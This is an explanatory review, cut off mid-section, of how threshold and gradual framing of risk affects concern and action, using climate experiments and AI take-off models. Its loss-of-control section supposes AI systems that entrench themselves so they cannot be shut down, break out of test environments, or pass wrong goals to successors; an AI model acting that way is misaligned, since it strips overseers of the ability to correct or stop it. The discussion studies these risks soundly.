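# How Tipping-Point and Discontinuity Language Affects Public Action on AI Risk

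## What tipping points, AI take-off and loss of control mean

Tipping-point language describes a risk as changing in kind once the world crosses a threshold. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often use it, saying that AI progress will suddenly accelerate when systems begin to improve themselves, or that people will lose control of the systems and never get it back. They could also describe the same danger as growing steadily from year to year, without a threshold. Their choice may affect how worried an audience becomes, whether it believes that anything would help, and whether anyone acts.

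The phrase "tipping point" comes from the study of racial segregation in American neighbourhoods, where Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling described white residents moving out once the non-white share of a neighbourhood passed a threshold. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* spread it in 2000, and climate researchers soon picked it up. According to *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025), they wanted to draw attention and create urgency. A 2008 paper, quoted in *Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024), argued that smooth projections could lull society into a false sense of security. A 2006 editorial in *Nature* had already raised the opposite worry, that a focus on tipping points might lead to fatalism. Both are predictions about psychology that experiments can test, and most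 experiments that isolate this wording use climate messages.

### Four claims inside one warning

A threshold message describes harm that starts, speeds up or becomes irreversible past a limit, while a gradual message describes the same risk as growing steadily without changing in kind. An invented threshold message about AI might read: "Past a certain point, AI systems will improve themselves and surpass us within weeks. Nobody will ever be able to switch them off again. We could reach that point in three years."

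The warning contains four claims: there is a limit, change beyond it is abrupt, the change is irreversible, and the limit is near. A writer can make any of these claims without the others.

Climate science shows that abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification do not always occur together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a tipping point as a critical threshold "beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so the change need not be either. Kopp and colleagues point out that the loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and feeds on itself, yet is not abrupt on human timescales. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature, but it now seems to shrink in proportion to warming, with no self-amplification and nothing to prevent its recovery. According to Nadeau and colleagues, a coral reef that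 passes its limit may change state in years, the Amazon rainforest in decades and an ice sheet over millennia.

How near a tipping point is is another separate question. One review put the tipping point for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that carries warm surface water north, between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming. Two speakers who agree about the physics will give their listeners very different deadlines if one stresses the low end of that range and the other stresses the high end.

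If a researcher compares a tipping-point text with a linear one and the two differ on all four claims, the researcher cannot tell which claim affected readers.

### The standard model of a tipping point

Researchers commonly model a tipping element, meaning a system that can tip, with a cubic equation, as *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) notes. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025), in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, use it for six parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon. In its simplest form it reads:

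dx/dt = λ + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, with values near −1 for the original state and near +1 for the tipped one. The symbol λ (lambda) stands for outside pressure, such as global warming. The term x is the self-amplifying feedback, which pushes the system away from zero more strongly the further it has moved. The term −x³ opposes that push, weakly near zero and strongly further out.

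The system is at rest when dx/dt = 0, which happens when λ = x³ − x. With no outside pressure (λ = 0), it can rest at x = −1, 0 or +1. If a small push moves it away from −1 or +1, it returns, but if a small push moves it away from 0, it keeps going. So −1 and +1 are stable, and 0 is an unstable point between them.

The curve x³ − x has a local peak of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. As the pressure λ rises, there is a resting place on the lower side until λ passes 0.385. Above that, only the upper resting place remains. By symmetry, when the pressure falls again, the upper resting place remains until λ drops below about −0.385. The table shows the system as the pressure slowly rises and then slowly falls.

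| Pressure λ | Resting state while λ rises | Resting state while λ falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.20 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

As the pressure λ rises from 0 to 0.38, the system drifts by about a third of a unit. Raising λ by another 0.01 moves it by almost two units. Reversing that last increase doesn't bring the system back, and neither does removing the pressure entirely. At λ = 0, the system that used to rest at −1 now rests at +1. To bring it back, λ has to fall well below zero. Physicists call this dependence on the path hysteresis. The term is more exact than "irreversible" because the system can return, but only after a much larger change in λ than the one that tipped it.

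The model can also represent a gradual message. *Resilience of networks to environmental stress* (2017) uses a version with adjustable feedback, dx/dt = −a + bx − x³, in which the curve of resting states folds back on itself only when b is above zero. When the feedback is dampening (b = −1), each level of pressure has exactly one resting state, which shifts smoothly as the pressure changes and returns when the pressure does. Threshold and gradual messages can therefore describe the same pressure and direction of change but different feedback.

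Tipping can be slower than the word suggests. Just past the limit, at λ = 0.39, the system takes about 33 units of time to move from −1 to +1, because it slows down as it passes the former resting place. At λ = 1 it takes about two. A unit can represent any length of time, and Bdolach and colleagues give each climate element its own timescale.

The limit is not always exact. Close to 0.385 the valley is shallow, and a random shock can push the system over the ridge before the pressure reaches the limit. Kopp and colleagues report something similar for the Atlantic circulation, which in some climate models collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions. They conclude that there may be no single threshold in outside pressure for it. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) also describes systems where the limit is on how fast the pressure rises. These systems tip if it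 rises too fast, even though they would have a stable state at every fixed level of pressure.

### Slow and fast take-off

Warnings of abrupt change from AI usually concern take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate take-off likely. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises his reasoning. He argued that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (how hard improvement is). After a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each gain in its intelligence increases the effort going into further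 gains. The guide's writer does not think the argument holds, and considers the step from rapid progress before crossover to an intelligence explosion the most controversial.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different measure in 2018, which Kokotajlo quotes in a historical study for the research group AI Impacts. By this measure, take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for doublings with no earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse.

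A "slow" take-off in this sense would still be fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas output growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. A take-off lasting a few years could easily be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, while a newspaper reader would probably call it sudden.

Economic growth is also an imperfect measure of take-off speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually but have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms it, so a slow take-off in technology would look like a fast one in output. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, therefore uses a measure closer to ability, the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could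 automate all of them. He predicted that this would take about three years, according to the essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, which compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each millimetre is only slightly higher than the last but the slope is still dangerously steep.

So speed and discontinuity are different properties. A curve can have no jump anywhere and still leave people very little time.

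### Where the threshold in a take-off lies

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. A simple equation shows what he took for granted:

dI/dt = c·I^r

I is the ability of AI systems, c sets the starting pace, and r measures the returns to research. When ability rises by 1%, the pace of improvement rises by r%. If effort grows as I^p and difficulty as I^s, Bostrom's ratio fits this form with r = p − s.

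With a starting value of I = 1 and c = 0.1 per year, ability initially grows by 10% a year whatever the value of r.

| Returns r | Ability after 5 years | Ability after 9 years | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 years | 2.5 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With r = 2, the formula I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) reaches infinity in year ten.

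The growth rate is c·I^(r−1), so whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above or below 1, not on I reaching a particular level. If r is 2, growth accelerates even while the systems are weak, and if r is 0.5, it keeps slowing however capable they become. The claim "Once AI reaches human level, progress will explode" therefore needs a further premise, that reaching human level raises r above 1.

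That premise might turn out to be true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the returns into two parts. One is the effect of past discoveries on the next discovery, which in most industries is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. The other is the loop in which better algorithms make more capable AI and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself when the sum of the two parts, r, is greater than 1. As AI does more of the research, the loop strengthens and r can rise above 1. It can also fall back below 1 if computing power, data or human judgement becomes the bottleneck. In the paper's models, full automation of AI research does not guarantee an explosion.

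They roughly estimate how much the productivity of AI research rises with each one-unit gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a rise of at least 15% per unit. They estimate that the rise has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that it has increased recently. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is extremely uncertain, but it gives the claim "the limit is near" a specific meaning.

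Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He adds that improvement comes in rounds, with one system helping to build the next, and that each round takes time. If there is a minimum time per round, ability cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, even with returns that would produce an explosion in the smooth equation. He thinks a plausible course is that growth speeds up while the rounds shorten, then settles into a very fast exponential, and then levels off at some ceiling.

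Ord also shows that whether progress looks sudden depends partly on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

The take-off equation has no second resting state and no hysteresis. It describes acceleration but not whether people could stop or undo what follows, so a warning that the change would be permanent needs other support.

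### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A fast take-off is one way this could happen. Ord lists some reasons: capabilities may advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond, bigger jumps between releases remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately capable systems, and a single AI with the wrong goals might corrupt all its successors.

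People could also lose control of an AI gradually. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion imagined a stock-trading AI that arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin many powerful financial firms, while leaving it running earns them money. The AI becomes harder to stop as its share of the economy grows, and after some years no one can control it, even though there was no particular day when control was lost.

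A sudden loss of control is not necessarily permanent, either. If a system breaks out of its test environment overnight and its operators cut the power in the morning, they have lost control abruptly and then regained it. In the trading AI example, people lose control gradually and perhaps cannot regain it by the end. "Discontinuity" refers to the shape of the change, while a point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo the outcome. People can reach that moment long before they see the damage, as with an ice sheet that has passed its limit but will take millennia to melt. A message about a point of no return therefore implies a deadline for action, which may fall well before anything dramatic happens.

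### What the experiments measure

Researchers who test such messages record several different reactions. The sample items here are illustrations.

| Outcome | Meaning | An item about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk perception | How likely, serious and worrying a person judges the risk to be | "How worried are you that people will lose control of AI?" |
| Urgency | The belief that action must come soon | "Governments must act within two years." |
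| Self-efficacy | The belief that one's own action can work | "I can do something that makes a difference." |
| Collective efficacy | The belief that a group's action can work | "Citizens acting together can change how companies build AI." |
| Response efficacy | The belief that a given measure can work | "Compulsory safety tests would reduce the danger." |
| Intention | What a person plans to do | "I will write to my representative." |
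| Costly behaviour | An act that takes real money, time or effort | The participant gives part of the study payment to a charity |

Concern about a risk and belief that action can help can move in opposite directions. Someone who learns that a change is irreversible may judge it more serious but also conclude that effort is pointless. Nadeau and colleagues raise the possibility that limited reversibility weakens people's belief in their own agency. Someone who learns that the limit is near may feel more urgency but less hope that any law could arrive in time. A study that measures only worry would miss this loss of agency and hope. Stated intentions are also weak evidence of action, since ticking a box takes almost no effort.

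Researchers use the effect size d to compare results across studies with different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If readers of a threshold message average 4.8 on a seven-point worry scale, readers of a gradual message average 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the threshold group scores above the gradual group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A researcher needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 with the usual test, and nearly 1,600 in each group for a d of 0.1.

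A study may therefore find no significant difference because the wording has no effect or because it had too few participants. The Bayes factor helps to tell these apart. It is the probability of the observed data if there is an effect, divided by the probability of the same data if there is none. A value of 5 means the data are five times as likely if there is an effect, so someone who began at even odds should now put the chance of an effect at about 83%. A value of one fifth is equally strong evidence for no effect, and values between roughly one third and 3 are weak evidence either way. The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researcher assumed in advance, so a sceptic may fairly question that assumption.

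## Whether threshold messages raise concern

In 2008, the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues warned that smooth projections could make people complacent. Research on how laypeople think about the climate gives this warning some support. Many people see warming as slow and cumulative, and tend to overlook feedback loops. Researchers have linked this view to a weaker sense of urgency and an exaggerated sense of control. If the view causes the complacency, a message that corrects it should raise concern.

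To raise concern, a threshold message has to convince readers that abrupt change is likely, and this belief then has to make them worry more. An experiment can test each step separately.

### Belief in abrupt change without more worry

Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022), in *Tipping points ahead?*, compared the two kinds of wording directly. In the summer of 2020 they recruited 398 people in Germany through social media, mailing lists and a recruitment service, and randomly assigned them to four groups. They excluded 17 people who failed attention checks, which left 381.

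Three of the four groups read the same short summary of facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing. The threshold group then read that, if emissions stayed the same, there would be "abrupt changes in the global climate as soon as global warming passes certain thresholds". The linear group instead read that there would be a "constant increase in global temperatures". Both texts ended with the same warning that the changes might exceed what civilisation and nature can adapt to. The facts-only group read a similar warning but no description of how the climate would change.

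The threshold and linear groups also watched an animated graph of temperature over time, drawn from left to right over six seconds. The linear group saw a straight line. The threshold group saw a smooth curve that rose roughly exponentially and showed no limit, although they had read about one. Neither group learned when a tipping point might come.

Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the group averages.

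| Question | Threshold (86 people) | Linear (87) | Facts only (99) | No message (109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are abrupt shifts in the climate? | 5.57 | 4.81 | 4.49 | 4.79 |
| How great is the risk from climate change? (eight questions) | 5.67 | 5.64 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Does it harm many people at once? | 2.84 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| How much control would we have if emissions did not fall? | 1.94 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 1.99 |
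| How bad does climate change feel? | 6.36 | 6.28 | 6.34 | 6.24 |

People who read about thresholds thought abrupt climate shifts were more likely than people who read the linear text did, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.54). The linear text barely changed this belief. Even people who read nothing rated the likelihood above the midpoint of the scale, so the audience did not start out convinced that the climate changes only smoothly.

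The second step failed. The four groups rated the overall risk almost identically, and the Bayes factor favoured "no difference" by about 81 to 1.

Formanski and colleagues had expected abruptness to raise concern by making climate change seem more catastrophic, less controllable and more unpleasant to think about. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. Participants placed climate change well towards the "chronic" end of the catastrophe scale, as something that harms people a few at a time, even when they had just read about abrupt shifts. Those readers may have taken "abrupt changes in the global climate" to concern ice and ocean currents, without imagining many deaths at once. The catastrophe measure was noisy, though, because answers to its two questions correlated only moderately. For the question about control, participants had to imagine that emissions did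 not fall. Nearly everyone answered close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a threshold message to lower the ratings.

Formanski and colleagues found no sign of the fatalism that critics of tipping-point language feared. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they believed that their own actions help or that people can succeed together. But participants read nothing about permanent or unavoidable change, so the experiment is a weak test of that fear.

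Participants could also enter a lottery for a €50 voucher and decide in advance how much of it to donate to an environmental organisation if they won. They pledged €22.46 on average, and 30% pledged everything. The threshold and linear groups each pledged about €7 more than the group that read nothing, and did not differ from each other (p = 0.78). The overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and the researchers had planned the analysis as exploratory. If the effect is real, it comes from seeing a definite prediction of either kind, not from threshold wording.

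### How small an effect could escape notice

The Bayes factor of 81 is less decisive than it looks, because it covers all four groups at once and depends on the effect size assumed in advance. The two groups relevant here, of 86 and 87 people, differ in their average risk ratings by d = 0.03. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −0.26 to 0.33. The German data are therefore evidence against a medium or large effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

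Suppose threshold wording either has no effect on risk perception or raises it by exactly d = 0.14. The averages of these two groups are only about 1.2 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is an increase of that size, which is almost no evidence either way.

A value of 0.14 is worth testing because Nadeau and colleagues reported it from a larger experiment in Norway. A polling company surveyed 851 Norwegian adults in October and November 2022. Participants rated how far they agreed that the climate crisis is serious, that they were personally concerned about it, and that "we must act quickly". They then spent two or three minutes reading a text about either tipping points or climate change in general, and answered the same questions again.

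Before participants read the texts, the researchers also asked what they knew about tipping points. Only 13% could give a correct example or name a correct feature, while 52% reported little or no familiarity with the term. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023) reports that about a quarter of people in Britain had not heard of any of ten examples of tipping points. Yet only 27% of the Norwegians who read the tipping-point text agreed that its content was new to them, compared with 17% of those who read the general text. Some may have recognised ideas they could not recall unprompted, and some may not have wanted to look uninformed.

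The table shows personal concern on a five-point scale where 1 means "completely agree", so a lower number means more concern.

| Text | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping points | 2.46 | 2.37 | −0.09 |
| Climate change in general | 2.54 | 2.54 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The figure of 0.14 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.27) compares the two groups' concern after reading. It overstates the text's effect because the tipping-point group was already slightly more concerned before reading, which can easily happen by chance with random assignment. That initial difference accounts for nearly half of the final gap. The paper's other estimate, 0.08 standard deviations, is close to what the change of 0.09 points implies.

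For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detection is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would fall short by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of studies would find a significant difference. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, d, so halving the effect quadruples the sample needed.

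| True effect d | People needed per group | Chance of detection with Formanski's groups (about 86 each) | Chance with Nadeau's groups (about 425 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 128 | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.14 | 800 | 15% | 53% |
| 0.08 | 2,450 | 8% | 21% |

Formanski and colleagues planned their study around an effect of 0.35, partly because an earlier, exploratory study of a tipping-point game had found 0.5. If the true effect is 0.08, an experiment with groups the size of theirs would miss it more than nine times in ten. The null result in Germany and the tiny effect in Norway therefore need not conflict.

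The last column understates the Norwegian study's sensitivity because it ignores the answers people gave before reading. Judging from the published statistics, these answers account for about 70% of the variation in the later ones. An analysis that removes this variation needs about 740 people per group to detect an effect of 0.08, while a simple comparison needs 2,450. Such an analysis also raises the Norwegian study's chance of detecting an effect of that size to a little over half.

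With that adjustment, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but this is modest evidence. The published tests cover only personal concern, which was one of three questions. The text about tipping points may have made people slightly more worried, but it did not increase their sense of urgency more than the general text did. In both groups, the share who completely agreed that "we must act quickly" rose from 39% to 44%, according to the supplement to Nadeau and colleagues' paper.

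An effect this small is normal for climate messages. The 0.09-point change is about 2% of the length of the five-point scale. The 2026 paper *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* describes a single large experiment that compared ten messages on the same outcomes among 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

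### What could have hidden a larger effect

The German participants were already worried, with an average risk rating of 5.63 out of 7. About two thirds were women, and nearly two thirds were in their twenties. Formanski and colleagues point out that alarmed people may have met the tipping-point scenario so often that it has become their default. The linear text would then be new to them and might even reassure them, but the group that read it rated the risk no lower than people who had read nothing.

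High concern can hide an effect if people have already reached the top of the scale. In Germany, the average was about one and a half standard deviations below the top, which left room for a moderate increase. The Norwegians had more room, since only 21% completely agreed before reading that they were personally concerned, and 18% disagreed.

In Norway, the change in answers came mostly from people who were already concerned. In the tipping-point group, the share who completely agreed rose from 23% to 32%, while the share who "quite" agreed fell from 36% to 29%. The share who disagreed hardly changed. The general text produced a similar but smaller shift, with complete agreement rising from 19% to 25%. A message that works this way strengthens existing concern but creates little concern among people who had none. If the pattern holds elsewhere, threshold messages are no more likely to raise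 concern in an indifferent audience than in an alarmed one.

The timing of the German experiment may also have mattered. It ran in the summer of 2020, when news about the coronavirus had made exponential growth unusually familiar, and the researchers suggest that a curve bending upwards may have had less impact than in other years.

A more serious limitation is that the German text was abstract. Its readers learned nothing about Greenland or the Amazon, about the feedbacks that would cause a sudden shift, or about when one might happen. Someone who reads only that "abrupt changes" will follow "certain thresholds" has little to connect with their own life. Formanski and colleagues suggest that adding dates and places would help.

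Readers of the Norwegian text learned that the Greenland ice sheet could melt irreversibly, that the Amazon could turn into savannah, and that a collapse of the Gulf Stream could suddenly make their region much colder. But the general text also covered Greenland, the Amazon and the Gulf Stream, so the comparison cannot show whether concrete examples strengthen a threshold message. The texts shared other features as well. Sorting the texts by the four claims that a threshold warning can contain shows what each experiment varied.

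| Claim | Germany: threshold text | Germany: linear text | Norway: tipping-point text | Norway: general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a limit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (1.5 °C) |
| Change is abrupt | Yes | No | Yes | No, but it accelerates |
| Change is irreversible | No | No | Yes | No |
| The limit is near | No | No | Yes | Yes (expected in the 2030s) |

In Germany, the researchers varied the limit and the abruptness together. In Norway, all participants read that warming above 1.5 °C would have severe effects and that choices over the next five to ten years would matter greatly. Only the tipping-point group also read that changes would be sudden and irreversible and that one tipping point could set off others. The general text was already an urgent warning with a limit, which may explain why the tipping-point text added so little and why both groups became equally keen to act quickly.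 Neither experiment compared a full warning that made all four claims with a message that made none.

### Speed or permanence

Nadeau and colleagues suggest that abruptness may not be the feature that worries people most. When they asked for an example of a tipping point, many of the 153 people who answered described the idea instead. Forty-six mentioned that the change cannot be undone, using phrases such as "point of no return". Eighteen mentioned feedbacks and thirteen a threshold, but only eight mentioned abrupt or accelerating change. An earlier survey of international policymakers by Manjana Milkoreit, a co-author of the paper, also found that irreversibility caused the most concern.

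The difference between the two experiments also supports this, since the Norwegian text mentioned irreversibility and had a detectable effect, while the German text did not mention it and had no detectable effect. All of this evidence is weak. People who associate tipping points with permanence do not necessarily worry more about permanence than about speed. "Point of no return" is also much more familiar than "non-linearity". The two experiments differed in country, year, length of text and sample size, any of which could explain the different results.

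A better test would use four versions of one text, describing the same harm as either sudden or gradual and either reversible or permanent. Researchers could then estimate how much suddenness and permanence each add to concern, and whether together they add more than the sum of their separate effects. The results would matter for warnings about AI because some stress sudden acceleration and others stress a permanent loss of control.

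### Disaster films and role-playing games

A few paragraphs on a screen may be too weak to change how people feel about a familiar danger. Other researchers have studied something much more vivid, the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down and an ice age begins abruptly. For *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed filmgoers in Britain. At least in the short term, people who had seen the film were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many expressed a strong motivation to act.

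They also became less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. *Does tomorrow ever come?* reports in its abstract that viewers had difficulty separating science from dramatised fiction. Their concern rose even as this belief fell, whereas in the German study belief in abrupt shifts rose and concern stayed the same. Lenton's hypothesis depends on belief producing concern, which neither study shows. The film's scenes of destruction may have frightened people regardless of what they thought of the science.

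Later studies of the film are inconclusive. Audiences in several countries came away seeing the climate as less stable, but a follow-up by Lowe with undergraduates in Norwich contributed to what Formanski and colleagues call inconsistent results. Studies of a disaster film also cannot isolate the effect of threshold language, because the film differs from a gradual message in far more than the suddenness of the change. It also has characters viewers care about and scenes of cities being destroyed.

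*The effects of serious gaming on risk perceptions of climate tipping points* (van Beek, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2022) tested active learning through a role-playing game. Scientists and non-governmental observers of the real climate negotiations negotiated global temperature goals, then imagined the futures that could follow from their collective decision, including the tipping points it might trigger. Their ratings of concern did not change significantly, but their comments suggested that some had become more worried, and tipping points came to seem less distant to them.

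The players already knew a great deal and were very concerned, so a ceiling effect is a more plausible explanation here than in the surveys. It is equally possible that the comments reflect an absorbing discussion with colleagues, because people who have just spent a session negotiating over catastrophe are likely to describe it as serious.

### Graphs that make gradual change look sudden

The most direct evidence that perceived discontinuity matters comes from experiments that contained no warning. Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people records of a steady trend in two formats. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* reports the work, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, describes how the idea began when Grace Liu,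 then an undergraduate, learned that a lake in Princeton, New Jersey, had stopped freezing reliably and that residents missed skating on it. The town had escaped floods and wildfires, but everyone could see whether the lake had frozen.

In the main experiment, 766 Americans read about a fictional town known for its cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph that marked whether the town's lake "froze" or "did not freeze" each winter. The researchers generated both kinds of data from a constant rate of change, with no jumps, and matched each pair of graphs so that their trends were equally strong.

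People who saw the lake graph rated the town as more affected by climate change than people who saw the temperature graph did, at 7.5 against 6.6 on a ten-point scale (d = 0.40). They even thought the temperature had risen more. The result held in a replication and in another experiment that added a trend line to the temperature graph. With real records from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

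In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues asked about 390 people whether the data contained a changepoint, which they defined as a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern. Seventy-three percent of those who saw the lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake graph group also agreed more closely on the year of the changepoint. The researchers call this an illusion of sudden change.

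They explain the illusion with a statistical model that looks for the most likely date of a break. It treats the data before and after each possible break as coming from two different distributions:

P(break after year i | data) ∝ P(data up to i | θ₁) × P(data after i | θ₂)

For the lake, θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances of freezing before and after the break. For the temperature graph, they are the average temperatures before and after the break, and the model also allows for ordinary year-to-year scatter. The formula assumes that, before anyone sees the data, every year is equally likely to be the break.

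In an invented example covering ten winters, a lake freezes in each of the first four, fails to freeze in the fifth, freezes in the sixth and never freezes again. If the break comes after the fourth winter, the best-fitting chance of freezing is 100% before it and one in six after it. The probability of the observed record is then (1/6) × (5/6)⁵, or about 0.067. If the break comes after the second winter, the probability is only 0.005. Of the nine possible positions for a break, those after the fourth and sixth winters together account for 72% of the probability, even though the lake's decline could still have been gradual.

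With temperatures, a slow rise is hard to distinguish from the scatter, so many years fit about equally well as the break. When Liu and colleagues set the scatter in the model far below its true value, sharp peaks appeared in the temperature data too. But the model assumes that a break exists and estimates only where it is. It can explain why people agree on the year of the break better than why they see one at all, since gradual change is not one of its possible results.

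People who saw a changepoint rated the town as more affected than people who did not, by 1.0 point with the lake graph and 0.7 points with the temperature graph. This is a correlation, and people who already think the change is dramatic may be more inclined to report a changepoint. The lake graph raised the share of people who saw a changepoint by 17 percentage points. As a rough estimate from the published averages, multiplying that increase by 0.7 to 1.0 points suggests the illusion could explain 0.11 to 0.17 points of the effect. This is roughly a fifth of the difference between the two formats in that experiment, which was about 0.77 points. A yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of how sudden a change looks, so the true share may be larger, but something else about the lake graph probably matters too.

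Liu and colleagues consider two possible explanations for the effect of yes-or-no data. Such data may take less effort to read, and a frozen lake may mean more to people than a number on a thermometer. To test the second explanation, they relabelled the same yes-or-no graph as "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F". The more emotional frozen-lake label made a difference when the trend was unclear, but not when it was obvious.

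These effects are much larger than the ones from Norway, but the outcome is different. Participants judged how much a town had already changed, with the evidence in front of them. The closest equivalent in the German experiment is the question about how likely abrupt shifts are. It also asked about something people had just read, and the difference was similarly large (d = 0.54). Judgements about a message's content seem much easier to shift than general concern about climate change, which has built up over years. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their graphs raise that concern or lead to action, and they leave the second question to future work.

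Anyone who wants to use the effect also faces a difficulty, because a graph of lake ice is accurate but part of its impact may come from people seeing a sudden jump that never happened. The researchers still recommend such graphs, and suggest similar yes-or-no records of white Christmases or summers disrupted by wildfire smoke. A community that can no longer skate in winter has lost something definite, even if the temperature rose smoothly.

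### Tests without published results

Cole and Constantino (2023) registered the experiment that would come closest to settling whether threshold messages raise concern, *The Effects of Communication about Climate Tipping Points on Collective Climate Action*. They planned to show people a factual mock news article about tipping points that are likely to be passed soon and would do nearly irreversible damage. They would then measure emotions, perceived risk and urgency separately, along with support for climate policy, willingness to pay for it, personal and collective efficacy, and behaviour. They also planned to ask whether people would sacrifice civil liberties, a possible harm of alarm that the German and Norwegian researchers did not measure. As of October 2026, they do not appear to have published any results.

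*Climate Tipping Points and Climate Anxiety*, a conference abstract from August 2026, outlines a research programme on whether news about tipping points makes people hopeless or cynical, but it reports no findings yet.

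## How a point of no return changes the belief that action can work

Worry depends on how bad the future looks. Willingness to act depends on how much better it would look if people acted, so a warning can push the two in opposite directions. The value a person sees in acting is:

value of acting = (chance of harm without action − chance of harm with action) × size of harm − cost

Concern roughly follows the chance of harm if no one acts, multiplied by the size of the harm. The benefit of acting depends on how much action would lower that chance.

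Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that people will lose control of AI if governments do nothing, and a 20% chance if they require safety tests. She then reads that AI systems will soon improve themselves in a matter of weeks, faster than any inspector can work. She raises her estimates to 60% without tests and 50% with them. In the table, the harm is 100 units and the cost of the tests is 15.

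| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without tests | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of harm with tests | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm without tests | 40 | 60 |
| Expected harm that tests would prevent | 20 | 10 |
| Value of the tests after their cost | 5 | −5 |

Her concern has risen by half, but the benefit she sees in the tests has halved, from 20 to 10, so at this cost she goes from supporting them to opposing them. She believes the warning, and her reasoning is sound. If she also learned that the loss of control would be permanent, she might count the harm as larger, but she would have to count it as twice as large to bring the benefit back to 20.

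Another article could have raised the first chance to 60% and left the second at 20%, for example by explaining that tests would catch such systems early. The benefit would then have doubled to 40. Her expected harm without tests would be 60 in both cases, so the two articles would leave her equally concerned.

The formula leaves out motives that do not depend on success, such as duty or anger, which lead some people to campaign for causes they expect to lose.

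### A limit ahead and a limit out of reach

Supporters of threshold messages expect a nearby limit to make acting now look decisive, while critics expect it to make action look futile. The same formula gives either prediction, depending on where the limit is placed.

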